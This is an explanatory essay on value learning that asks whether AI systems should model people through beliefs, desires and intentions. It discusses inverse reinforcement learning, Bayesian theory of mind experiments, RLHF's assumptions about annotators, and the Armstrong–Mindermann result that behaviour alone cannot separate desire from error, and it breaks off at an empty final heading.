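# Should value-learning AI model people in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions?

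## What does a value-learning system need a model of the human mind for?

Value learning means getting an AI system to learn what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings or writing, instead of having someone write it down in advance. Researchers turned to it because nobody can list everything people care about with the right weights, and even small errors in the list can lead to bad results once a capable system pursues it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah writes in the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* that machine learning is good at finding the correct hypothesis in a vast space of candidates when it has data, so the hope is that data on human behaviour might be used to identify what people want.

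Every value-learning system contains a human model, the explicit or implicit part that represents a person and predicts what they do. Some researchers would build this model from the categories people apply to each other every day, chiefly belief, desire and intention. Others would let it use whatever internal variables best predict behaviour.

### Copying people and helping them

A system that only copies people needs no model of what they want. A program trained to imitate club chess players will play like them, blunders included. Shah points out that imitation can at best match human performance. To do better, a system has to distinguish what people were trying to do from what they did, which is difficult. Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that improving on the person being learned from requires modeling that person's mistakes, and that the usual methods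 give no guidance on how to separate the "good" part of human decisions from the "bad" part.

The usual methods start from a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Inverse reinforcement learning uses observed behaviour to look for the reward function the agent appears to be pursuing. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the task as recovering a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", a definition that relies heavily on the behaviour being optimal.

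Suppose a woman buys a two-pound lottery ticket every Friday, although the tickets pay back only one pound on average. A perfect maximiser who cared only about the expected amount of money would keep the two pounds. A method that assumes perfect maximisation cannot attribute her purchases to habit or to a misjudged chance of winning. It can only adjust the reward function, so it must infer that owning a ticket, or gambling itself, is worth at least a pound to her. Similarly, fastening a seatbelt takes a couple of seconds and lowers the risk of death, so the method must infer that a driver who doesn't wear one values driving without it or places little value on staying alive. A system that acted on these inferences would indefinitely protect people's lottery tickets and unbelted journeys as things of value.

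The method reaches this answer by assumption, regardless of the facts about this particular buyer. Some of it may be true, since many people enjoy a few days of daydreaming about the jackpot.

Most working systems therefore assume something softer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify the most common version as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c grows with its expected utility:

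P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

U(c) is the utility of the choice, E is the average over possible outcomes, and β is a "rationality parameter". A person with β = 0 chooses at random, and the probability that they take the best option approaches 1 as β increases. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, a person with β = 1 picks it about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it about 95% of the time.

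This allows for mistakes, but only random ones. For any β above zero, the model assigns a higher value to whichever of two options a person picks more often, so the woman who buys a lottery ticket every Friday for ten years still counts as someone who loves lottery tickets. Real departures from rationality are mostly systematic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, loss aversion, anchoring and the misjudging of very high and very low probabilities, the last of which is an obvious possible explanation for buying lottery tickets. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

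The natural repair is a richer account of the planner, which is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including any biases. But the more of a person's behaviour the model can attribute to error, the less any single action reveals about what they want.

### Belief, desire and intention

Anyone who knew the ticket buyer would instead ask whether she overestimates her chances, likes the daydream, or has promised to put in her share of an office syndicate. Philosophers call this everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by their mental states folk psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, last revised November 2025) lists "commonsense psychology" and "belief-desire psychology" among its other names. A belief is how a person takes the world to be, a desire is how they want it to be, and an intention is what they have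 decided to do.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain or predict what they do. On the encyclopedia's standard account, this requires at least understanding what kind of state the other person is in, what that state is about, and how mental states affect one another. The third requirement is especially important because, for example, believing that a lottery ticket will win leads someone to buy it only if they also want the money.

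A system meant to help her needs to respond differently to each explanation of the same purchase. If she has the odds wrong, she would probably want to hear the right ones. If she enjoys the daydream, a lecture on probability would irritate her. If she has made a promise to colleagues, a reminder on Friday morning would be useful.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give a small example of how a learner can mistake a belief for a desire. A person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly compares two short clips of it moving on a grid and says which they prefer. In one clip the robot takes one time step towards the left edge, and in the other it takes two steps a different way. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer the longer clip, while someone with the same goal who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the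 left reappears on the right, will prefer the shorter one. Suppose that the grid does not wrap, and that the learner is built with the correct map and the assumption that the person knows it too. If the person prefers the left-hand clip, one common method can explain this only by placing a large reward at the left edge, where there is nothing anyone wants. Marklund and Van Roy make the same point with chess, where a person who wants only to win may keep choosing clips in which the opponent's queen is captured, because they believe that capturing it helps them win.

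AI researchers adopted the scheme of belief, desire and intention from the philosophy of action as a way to build machines. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treated intentions as elements of partial plans that people carry forward and reason from. He had already argued in *Two Faces of Intention* against reducing intentions to desires and beliefs, because "we are planning creatures" who often settle matters ahead of time. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this into a formal logic in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), giving intention the same status as belief and desire.

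Their later paper, *BDI Agents* (1995), uses air traffic control to explain why a machine might need all three. The system's beliefs are its information about the world, such as wind readings from a few aircraft. Its desires are its objectives, which may conflict, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01, and getting as many aircraft as possible onto the runway. Decision theory uses only these two to choose a course of action, but the wind can change while the system is calculating or carrying out the result. Recalculating at every change wastes time in which the wind may change again, and sticking to the old plan regardless risks failure. Rao and Georgeff therefore added intentions, a stored record of the currently chosen course of action, which the system reconsiders only now and then. They described an implementation called OASIS, which was then being tested at Sydney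 airport. Decision theorists had complained that three attitudes were too many, and some sociologists and AI researchers that three were too few. Rao and Georgeff argued that all three were necessary in such settings, but did not claim that they were adequate.

In an air traffic system, an engineer builds beliefs, desires and intentions into the software as components. Value learning uses the same categories to model the person the software serves, although nobody designed her mind that way. Value-learning models also tend to omit intention. Evans and colleagues' model, for example, has variables for beliefs, utilities and a bias towards immediate rewards, and leaves the planner to compute the course of action.

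### Labelled parts, or none

A belief–desire model is a human model with separate, labelled variables for what the person believes and what they want. An engineer can point to one number for how likely the ticket buyer thinks she is to win and another for how much she wants to win. Typically, the program estimates these numbers from her actions using Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. A black-box predictor is a human model that developers train only to predict behaviour, with no labelled mental states. Some part of it may well track her estimate of the odds, but developers did not design that part or label it.

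Mixed designs lie between the two. Some include a labelled component for the person's goals and learn everything else from data. Shah discussed one such attempt in an interview with Filan (2020). People don't pursue their goals optimally, and exactly how they fall short can't be coded in because nobody knows, so Shah tried to learn the shortfalls and the goals together. Another mixed design is the bottleneck, in which the model's predictions must pass through a small set of labelled variables but the rest of the model can be opaque.

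Deployed language models are close to the unlabelled end. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer, a reward model learns to predict those choices, and developers then fine-tune the language model to score highly on the reward model. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains, trains the language model on the pairs directly. Developers now also use written principles in training. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Human ratings are still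 in use, and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

RLHF contains an implicit model of the human annotator, even though nobody builds one explicitly. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, it assumes that each annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures this preference, and that pooling the answers cancels out the errors. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the probability that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 as logistic(β(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses and the logistic function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options. Developers usually fix one β for all annotators and all comparisons, so bias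 is treated as random noise.

Horter and colleagues illustrate the danger with a famous puzzle about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reward model trained on these judgments learns to score the fallacy above the correct answer. The formula also has no term for what the annotator believes. One annotator may prefer a false answer because she thinks it is true, and another because it flatters her, but their choices look the same in the data.

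The built-in assumptions matter more for some tasks than for others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one, record stable preferences. Contested judgements are less reliable. When they filtered out the annotators with the most inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Assumptions about people can also come from outside the training formula. A language model has learned from vast amounts of text by people about people, and may have formed a working model of them that no developer specified. For these systems, the question is which implicit human model they already have.

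### Predicting, existing and deciding

Disputes about belief–desire models tend to conflate three questions, though answering one does not settle the others. The first is which categories best predict behaviour. The second is which categories are real, in the sense that they correspond to something in people's heads. The third is which categories a system should use when it decides what to do for people.

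Experiments can answer the question about prediction by giving two models the same data and comparing how well they forecast behaviour that neither has seen. But the smoker example shows that accurate forecasts may be of little use to someone who wants help. A system that correctly predicts every cigarette might still treat supplying more of them as a way to help.

Whether beliefs and desires are real is a question for philosophy and cognitive science, and answering it does not settle whether machines should model people in those terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "heavy-duty" views, on which everyday talk of beliefs refers to inner states that cause behaviour, from "light-duty" views, on which such talk is useful but does not commit the speaker to those states. The best-known light-duty view is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a thing's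 behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Eliminativists hold that folk psychology is a false theory and that the states it describes do not exist. Someone with a light-duty view could still want machines to reason about beliefs and desires, because people make requests in those terms and because, as the encyclopedia notes, many moral, legal and clinical practices are thought to rest on them. For a task like forecasting traffic, even someone sure that beliefs are real inner states could prefer a black box.

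The question of what a system should use has an ethical side that the other two questions lack. Even a complete physical description of the ticket buyer, atom by atom, that predicted every purchase she will ever make would not identify any of them as a mistake. Calling a purchase a mistake means that it failed to serve what she wanted, or that she would not have made it had she known the odds, and both are claims about her desires and beliefs. This may be a weaker reason to build those categories in than defenders of folk-psychological models think. A helpful system does need some way to distinguish what a person is after from what she happens to do, but it need not be the one people already use on each other, which divides the mind into beliefs, desires and intentions.

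## How does a belief–desire model work out what a person wants?

A belief–desire model takes an account of how beliefs and desires lead to action and applies it in reverse, to find the beliefs and desires that would have made a person's action likely. This is called inverse planning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it to vision. A graphics program turns a scene into an image, and the visual system has to recover the scene from the image. Many scenes could produce the same image, just as many states of mind could lead to the same walk to the shops, so both inferences depend on prior knowledge of what is likely. When the method infers beliefs as well as goals, researchers call it Bayesian theory of mind.

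### From the action back to the mind

The model begins with a prior, which is a probability for each combination of belief and desire before the person does anything. It might come from what most shoppers buy, or from what this shopper bought last month. The model also needs a rule for how people choose, and nearly all of these models use the Boltzmann rule, here with the person's belief and desire written in:

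P(action | belief, desire) ∝ exp(β · E[U(action)])

The desire supplies the utilities U, and the belief supplies the probabilities used in the average E. As before, a higher β means a more reliable chooser. Bayes' rule then runs from the action back to the mental states:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The program gives a combination of belief and desire a higher probability if it was plausible to begin with and would have made the observed action likely. It then finds the probability of a desire by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that include it.

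Suppose Ben takes a can of anchovies from a supermarket shelf and leaves the tuna beside it. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think he has picked it up. This example comes from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), which gives no probabilities. For illustration, suppose the prior is 0.9 that Ben wants tuna and 0.1 that he wants anchovies, and that he has a 0.95 probability of taking the can he believes contains what he wants. That matches a β of about 3 if the right can is worth one unit of utility more than the wrong one.

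If the model assumes that Ben knows which can is which, then

P(wants anchovies | takes anchovies) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 0.68.

Now allow a 0.05 chance that he has the cans mixed up. A Ben who wants anchovies gets them if he has the cans straight and chooses as he means to, or if he has them mixed up and also slips, which comes to 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. A Ben who wants tuna ends up with anchovies through a slip or a mix-up, with probability 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. The answer becomes

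(0.1 × 0.905) / (0.1 × 0.905 + 0.9 × 0.095) = 0.0905 / 0.1760 ≈ 0.51.

If a misleading label raises the chance of a mix-up to 0.5, Ben takes the anchovies half the time whatever he wants, and the answer falls back to the prior of 0.10. The full set of explanations looks like this:

| Explanation of the purchase | Mix-up chance 0.05 | Mix-up chance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants anchovies, has the cans straight | 51.3% | 9.5% |
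| Wants anchovies, has them mixed up, slips | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Wants tuna, has the cans straight, slips | 24.3% | 4.5% |
| Wants tuna, has them mixed up | 24.3% | 85.5% |

When the label is misleading, the purchase is no evidence of Ben's tastes, but it raises the probability that he is confused from 50% to 86%. Because the model includes a variable for Ben's beliefs, the purchase can change the estimate of what he believes instead of the estimate of what he likes.

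For a single purchase with the ordinary label, a model with no belief variable would also give 0.51 if it assumed that Ben picks the wrong can 9.5% of the time. The two models give different results if Ben takes anchovies on three visits without having opened a can. Under the noise model, he would have to slip three separate times if he wanted tuna, so the probability that he wants anchovies rises to 99%. Under the model with the belief variable, one mix-up could explain all three purchases, because it lasts until something corrects it. The probability therefore rises to only about 68% and stays there however many cans he buys without opening one. This model also shows that it would be useful to tell Ben what is in the can.

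### How people read each other

Psychologists developed these models to explain how people understand one another, and tested them against people's judgements. In Baker and colleagues' study, 16 volunteers watched films of a dot moving around a simple maze. They were asked to imagine the dot was an alien heading for one of three marked goals, and whenever the film paused, they rated how likely each goal was.

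One version of the model gave the alien a single fixed goal, another let its goal change, and a third let it visit a subgoal on the way. Every version assumed that the alien knew the maze, so only its goals had to be inferred. The researchers compared these versions with a rule of thumb that the alien's goal is whatever it last moved towards. They measured success by correlation, where 1 means that a model's numbers rise and fall exactly in step with people's ratings and 0 means that they are unrelated.

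The changing-goal model scored 0.97 and the rule of thumb 0.96. The difference came mostly from mazes with a gap in the wall. When the alien walked around the wall, volunteers gave lower ratings to any goal it could have reached sooner through the gap. They still counted the detour against those goals a few steps later, when the alien's latest moves no longer favoured either of the main candidates. The rule of thumb doesn't take the earlier detour into account at that point.

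In a second experiment, volunteers judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point on its path. The changing-goal model scored 0.95 and the fixed-goal model 0.57. In a third, they watched several trips and predicted the alien's route from a new starting point. The subgoal model scored 0.96 and the changing-goal model 0.54. The general method did well throughout, but a different model of goals scored highest in the last experiment, which is weaker support than if one model, chosen in advance, had scored highest in all three.

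The food-truck study, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), added beliefs to the model. A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building to a parking spot he could not see before, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find a Mexican truck, although none appears in the scene.

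To reach this conclusion the model has to follow what the student can see. For a single step, its calculation is

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S).

S is the actual situation, P is what the student sees of it, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after looking, D is his desires, and A is his action. From right to left, the terms cover what was likely at the start, what he would see, how that would change his beliefs, and what he would then do. Each step he walks takes a little effort, so a long walk is evidence of a strong desire.

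Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people watched someone search for lunch and worked out from his path where three hidden food carts were. Baker and colleagues compared the full model with two simplified versions and with a formula that predicted the ratings directly from the direction of movement.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
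|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs from the model made it worse at predicting what people thought the student *wanted*, as well as what they thought he believed. This repeats the anchovy result in human judgements. The evidence on beliefs alone is weaker, since the movement formula predicted belief judgements as well as the full model did, though it had ten weights fitted to the ratings. The 0.91 for desires also somewhat overstates the model's success, because within each of the seven types of scenario, its predictions about desire were almost unrelated to people's judgements. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the student's path made no sense for a rational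 agent. That is reasonable in a study of how people interpret sensible behaviour, but a value-learning system would often encounter such paths.

None of this shows that people judge others' desires correctly. The student was a triangle on a screen with no favourite truck, so the volunteers' answers could not be right or wrong. A high correlation means only that the model agreed with them. Baker and colleagues accept that people may assume others are rational in settings where they are not. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum likewise say in *Learning Structured Preferences* that models of this kind treat rationality as something the observer assumes, without claiming that the person observed is rational. A system that matched human judgement perfectly would also make human mistakes, such as that of the host who takes an empty plate as proof that the guest enjoyed the fish.

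### People who don't know and can't wait

The student in the food-truck study may have false beliefs, but he plans sensibly given those beliefs. Evans and colleagues wanted to infer the preferences of people who also plan badly. Their model discounts a reward that is d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the person is. If k = 1 and each step is a day, someone offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow values the larger sum at only $55 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the same person values the two sums at about $3.23 and $3.44 and chooses the $110, but on the thirtieth day they change their mind and take the $100.

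People differ in whether they foresee their own temptations. In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she ends up there instead. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. From a path like either of these, the model estimates the person's utilities, beliefs, impatience and randomness together, along with whether they foresee temptation.

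A model that allows for impatience can infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. In one test, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, reaching the café by Beth's roundabout route. A model without impatience infers that they prefer doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of seven points. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would infer a preference for the café, but it is evidence against the idea that they simply go by what someone chooses most often.

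In another experiment, people saw a single trip, with no background on the traveller, and wrote their own explanations for it. Many suggested a false belief, for example that Beth was heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model also rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation, because giving in to temptation explains the path only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

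The model can find only the kinds of error it has variables for. If Beth took the long way round to avoid a former colleague, the model would still have to attribute the detour to temptation, ignorance, taste or chance. If its list of errors is wrong, its estimate of what she wants may be wrong too. Behaviour alone also cannot show how much of what she does is due to error.

### Letting a language model propose the explanations

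In all of these experiments, researchers listed the possible desires in advance: three goals, three trucks, a handful of restaurants. Nobody could list everything a person might want. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to generate the list instead. Given a description of the scene, the language model proposes possible preferences, then estimates how likely each available action would be if the person had a given preference. The method then uses ordinary arithmetic to apply Bayes' rule to these estimates.

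One test of the system used a version of the food-truck problem. Someone walks past a Chinese restaurant to check on a Japanese one, finds it closed and goes back to the Chinese one. The language model GPT-4o proposed 20 hypotheses about this person's tastes. The full system gave a probability of 48.4% to the natural reading, that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When GPT-4o judged the same hypotheses directly, it gave that reading 1.2%. In a version where the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the full system correctly gave that reading only 0.3%.

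Results were more mixed on a benchmark of 300 scenes in which the system has to work out what object someone is looking for in a flat. The system scored 67.5% overall, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. On scenes where the person had a false belief about where things were, it scored 46.6%, slightly above GPT-4's 42.7% and well below people's 76.7%. A belief variable should help most in those scenes, but it is evidently not enough if the language model is poor at estimating how a mistaken person would act.

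Other systems rely more on the language model. In Ying, Truong and colleagues' *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025), the language model reads the instructions and pictures from an experiment and writes the whole model of the person as a short program, which a separate inference engine then runs. On the original food-truck scenes, this system's correlations with people's ratings were 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. When the same language model wrote the program and also did the inference, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19. OpenAI's o3, a much stronger model, reached 0.52 and 0.45 working alone, although it roughly matched the combined system on most of a set of maze puzzles with keys and doors. Language models have improved a lot since, so these gaps may have narrowed.

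*AutoToM*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), also leaves the choice of mental variables to the program. In one of its stories, a monkey nibbles a florist's roses while she isn't looking, and the question is whether she thinks they are still fresh. The program's first model contains only the state of the roses, what she saw and what she believes, and it puts the probability that she does at 50%. The program then adds her goal and her actions, so that it can take into account that she goes on arranging the bouquet. It keeps an added variable if the gain in certainty outweighs a small penalty for complexity. The program averaged 80.9% on five benchmarks, against 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. But a variable can meet this standard by making the program more certain of a wrong answer, and Zhang and colleagues report that the program sometimes leaves out a variable that matters.

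Gelpí and colleagues' system and AutoToM both calculate the probabilities of labelled beliefs and desires from numbers supplied by a language model, which is a black box. An engineer can see that a system gave "likes Japanese food" a probability of 48%, but can't see how the language model judged what a lover of Japanese food would do. A desire that the language model never proposes gets no probability, however well it would have explained the evidence. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the proposals may be biased or stereotyped.

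### Inferring one value from another

All of these methods infer desires from actions, but people never act on most of what they care about. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. For example, few people have ever had to flee a scorpion in their bedroom, but nearly everyone would rather not find one there. A music service can guess which new songs someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners, but that approach needs precedents, which don't exist for new technologies or new kinds of catastrophe. More capable systems have to judge more of these outcomes.

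People seem able to work out what others want anyway, even others they have never met. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, since it would threaten other things the cousin surely values, such as health. The proposal is to have machines reason in the same way. If Miriam wants to avoid flu and thinks the vaccine helps, a system can infer, before she acts, that she values being vaccinated. It can also infer that she wants to avoid flu from seeing her get the vaccine.

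The value of an outcome o is then its value for its own sake, r(o), plus whatever it contributes to other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

The symbol ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own. The second line simplifies to (P(x | o) − P(x | ¬o)) × (V(x) − V(¬x)), which is how much o changes the chance of x, multiplied by how much x matters to the person. Suppose Miriam thinks the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and she rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. The impact is 0.06 × 100 = 6. If her dislike of needles makes r −2, being vaccinated is worth 4 to her. If she believes she is already immune, the impact is zero and being vaccinated is worth −2.

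De Font-Reaulx notes that the probabilities in the formula should describe what would happen if o were brought about, because a correlation could mislead. The sum should also cover only the direct effects of o. If avoiding flu lets Miriam go to a wedding, the value of the wedding is already part of the value of avoiding flu, so adding it separately would count it twice.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, may infer from Miriam's visit to the clinic that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for predicting that she cares about flu, or that she will lose interest in the vaccine once she is immune.

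The argument depends on whether real people's values fit together like this. De Font-Reaulx claims "overwhelming empirical support" from neuroscience, citing studies that explain motivation and many other mental functions as calculations of expected value. The paper adds no test of its own. Even if brains calculate expected values when people make choices, a person's values over a whole life may not fit together through one consistent set of beliefs. Someone who plans to wait for the $110 and then takes the $100 has ranked the same two outcomes in opposite orders. The scorpion example doesn't settle the question either, because many people would object just as strongly to a large, harmless spider, and no calculation about their health explains that. A language model could also have learned from ordinary text that people don't want scorpions in their bedrooms, without inferring it from more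 basic values.

There is better evidence that people expect some structure in other people's values. Bergen and colleagues told 480 people which of two bundles of goods someone had chosen and asked what that person should choose next. The answers depended on how the goods were related, for example whether they could replace each other, like two brands of cherry soda, or had to be used together, like bicycle wheels and frames. But for goods that have to be used together, a crude rule that copied the proportions chosen last time fitted people's answers about as well as the economic model did. This is again evidence about how people interpret each other's choices.

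Inference from value to value is probably most reliable when someone has a settled goal and clear beliefs about how to reach it, as Miriam does. It is less reliable for tastes, fears and habits, so its conclusions about those are better treated as guesses to check with the person. It can also reveal that a value rests on a mistake. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who smokes only because they wrongly think it has almost no effect on their health. The formula gives a cigarette a much lower value with a doctor's probabilities than with the smoker's, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open which value an AI should act on.

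## Can behaviour alone show which part is desire and which is error?

All the methods described so far assume something about how well people pursue what they want. For example, they assume that Ben almost always takes the can he means to take, or that Beth's weakness for doughnuts follows a known formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without any such assumption a system could learn nothing about what a person wants, even if it could predict everything that person would ever do. They also argued that telling the system to prefer simple explanations would not help.

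### Any reward fits any behaviour

A person's policy, π, specifies what they would do in every possible situation. R is the person's reward function, and p is the planner that turns it into a policy. A pair (p, R) is a possible explanation of the person if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching the person for longer can't teach it anything.

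Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. Since this works for any R, behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

Nobody thinks that people act in complete disregard of what they want, but rejecting such a planner for that reason relies on a belief about how people plan, and the system was supposed to work without one. Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, leaves a rational person's choices unchanged. Others can be resolved with more observation. If a system can't tell whether a driver likes the coast road or has no other way home, it can watch the same driver somewhere with more roads. More observation doesn't help separate the planner from the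 reward, because π already includes the driver's choices on every road. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

A cautious system might hope to find a course of action that is tolerable whatever the person wants. There isn't one. The regret of a policy q is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues the bound

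max over R of Reg(q, R) ≥ ½ × (max over q′ and R of Reg(q′, R)).

For any policy q the system might follow, some reward function gives q at least half the largest possible regret. The proof uses the reward function R with the largest gap, G, between its best and worst policies. Under R, the regret of q is its distance from the best policy. Under −R, the best and worst policies change places, so the regret of q is its distance from the policy that was worst under R. The two distances add up to G, so at least one is G/2 or more.

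### Four readings of one smoker

Suppose a man smokes a cigarette every evening. Here are four explanations of why.

| Reading | Reward for the cigarette | Planner | What a system serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| He enjoys it and is rational | +1 | Picks the action with the highest reward | Keep him supplied |
| He hates it and is perversely irrational | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Take his cigarettes away |
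| He wants nothing | 0 | Smokes every evening regardless | Anything at all |
| He wants to stop and is weak-willed | +2 tonight, −3 tomorrow | Gives too much weight to tonight | Help him stop |

Suppose, on the weak-willed reading, that he divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d, as in Evans and colleagues' model with k = 1. Tonight the cigarette is worth 2 − 3/2 = 0.5 to him, so he smokes it. A week in advance, the same cigarette is worth 2/8 − 3/9, or about −0.08, so he sincerely plans not to smoke it.

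All four readings predict every cigarette he smokes, so even perfect prediction can't show which one is right. The perverse and weak-willed readings imply similar help with smoking but different treatment of the rest of his life. If he is perverse in everything, he also hates his dinner and his daughter's phone calls, and the system should stop both.

Looking at what else the smoker does can't settle the question, because π already includes all of his behaviour. He might buy nicotine patches in the morning and tell his friends that he wishes he could quit, but all three explanations can account for this. The contented smoker enjoys doing both, as well as smoking in the evening. The perverse smoker hates all three activities, and the man who wants nothing simply does them. Most people would rightly find these explanations absurd, but they would be relying on what they already believe about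 people.

Knowing the kind of error may not be enough either. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that when agents have forms of impatience like the smoker's, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best policy. So even a system that correctly models the smoker as weak-willed could be unable to infer what he would do if he weren't.

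### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tried the same approach, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for the smoker's whole policy is a million characters long. Any program that produces a pair (p, R) also gives π, once it has a short extra instruction to apply p to R. So no pair that fits can have a program much shorter than a million characters. But a few extra characters also turn the program for π into a pair, in at least three ways:

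- (p_π, 0) combines the indifferent planner, which follows π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything. This is the man who wants nothing.
- (p_g, R_π) combines a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This is the contented smoker.
- (−p_g, −R_π) reverses both, so that the planner seeks out the lowest reward and the person gets a penalty for everything they do. This is the perverse smoker.

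Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. All three are about as short as any explanation can be.

The sensible pair probably has to be longer, because it contains a detailed account of the person's mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include the strength of the effect in each case. The degenerate pairs leave this out, since they imply that people either never make mistakes or always make the same one. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture. Their evidence is that human judgements about rationality are intricate and that nobody has found a simple recipe for them after centuries of trying.

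The argument from reversal is stronger. Starting from the sensible pair of planner and reward function, whatever it is, we can flip the sign of every reward and have the planner flip it back before using it. The new pair predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its description is only a few characters longer, but a system that maximised the new reward function would do the opposite of what the person wants.

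These lengths depend on the programming language. In a language where the single character "0" stood for the sensible pair, that pair would be the simplest explanation. Switching between two languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as applying a planner to a reward or flipping a sign have short programs. This seems fair, because anyone who designed a language to favour the sensible pair would already have to know what it was. They also found that counting a program's running time as well as its length made little difference.

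The proof's reliance on Kolmogorov complexity may be a more important limitation. In a note on Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Shah points out that the proof is specific to this measure and does not clearly extend to the methods engineers use to keep their models simple. Shah still takes the proof as a sign that those methods would fail too.

### Looking inside the head

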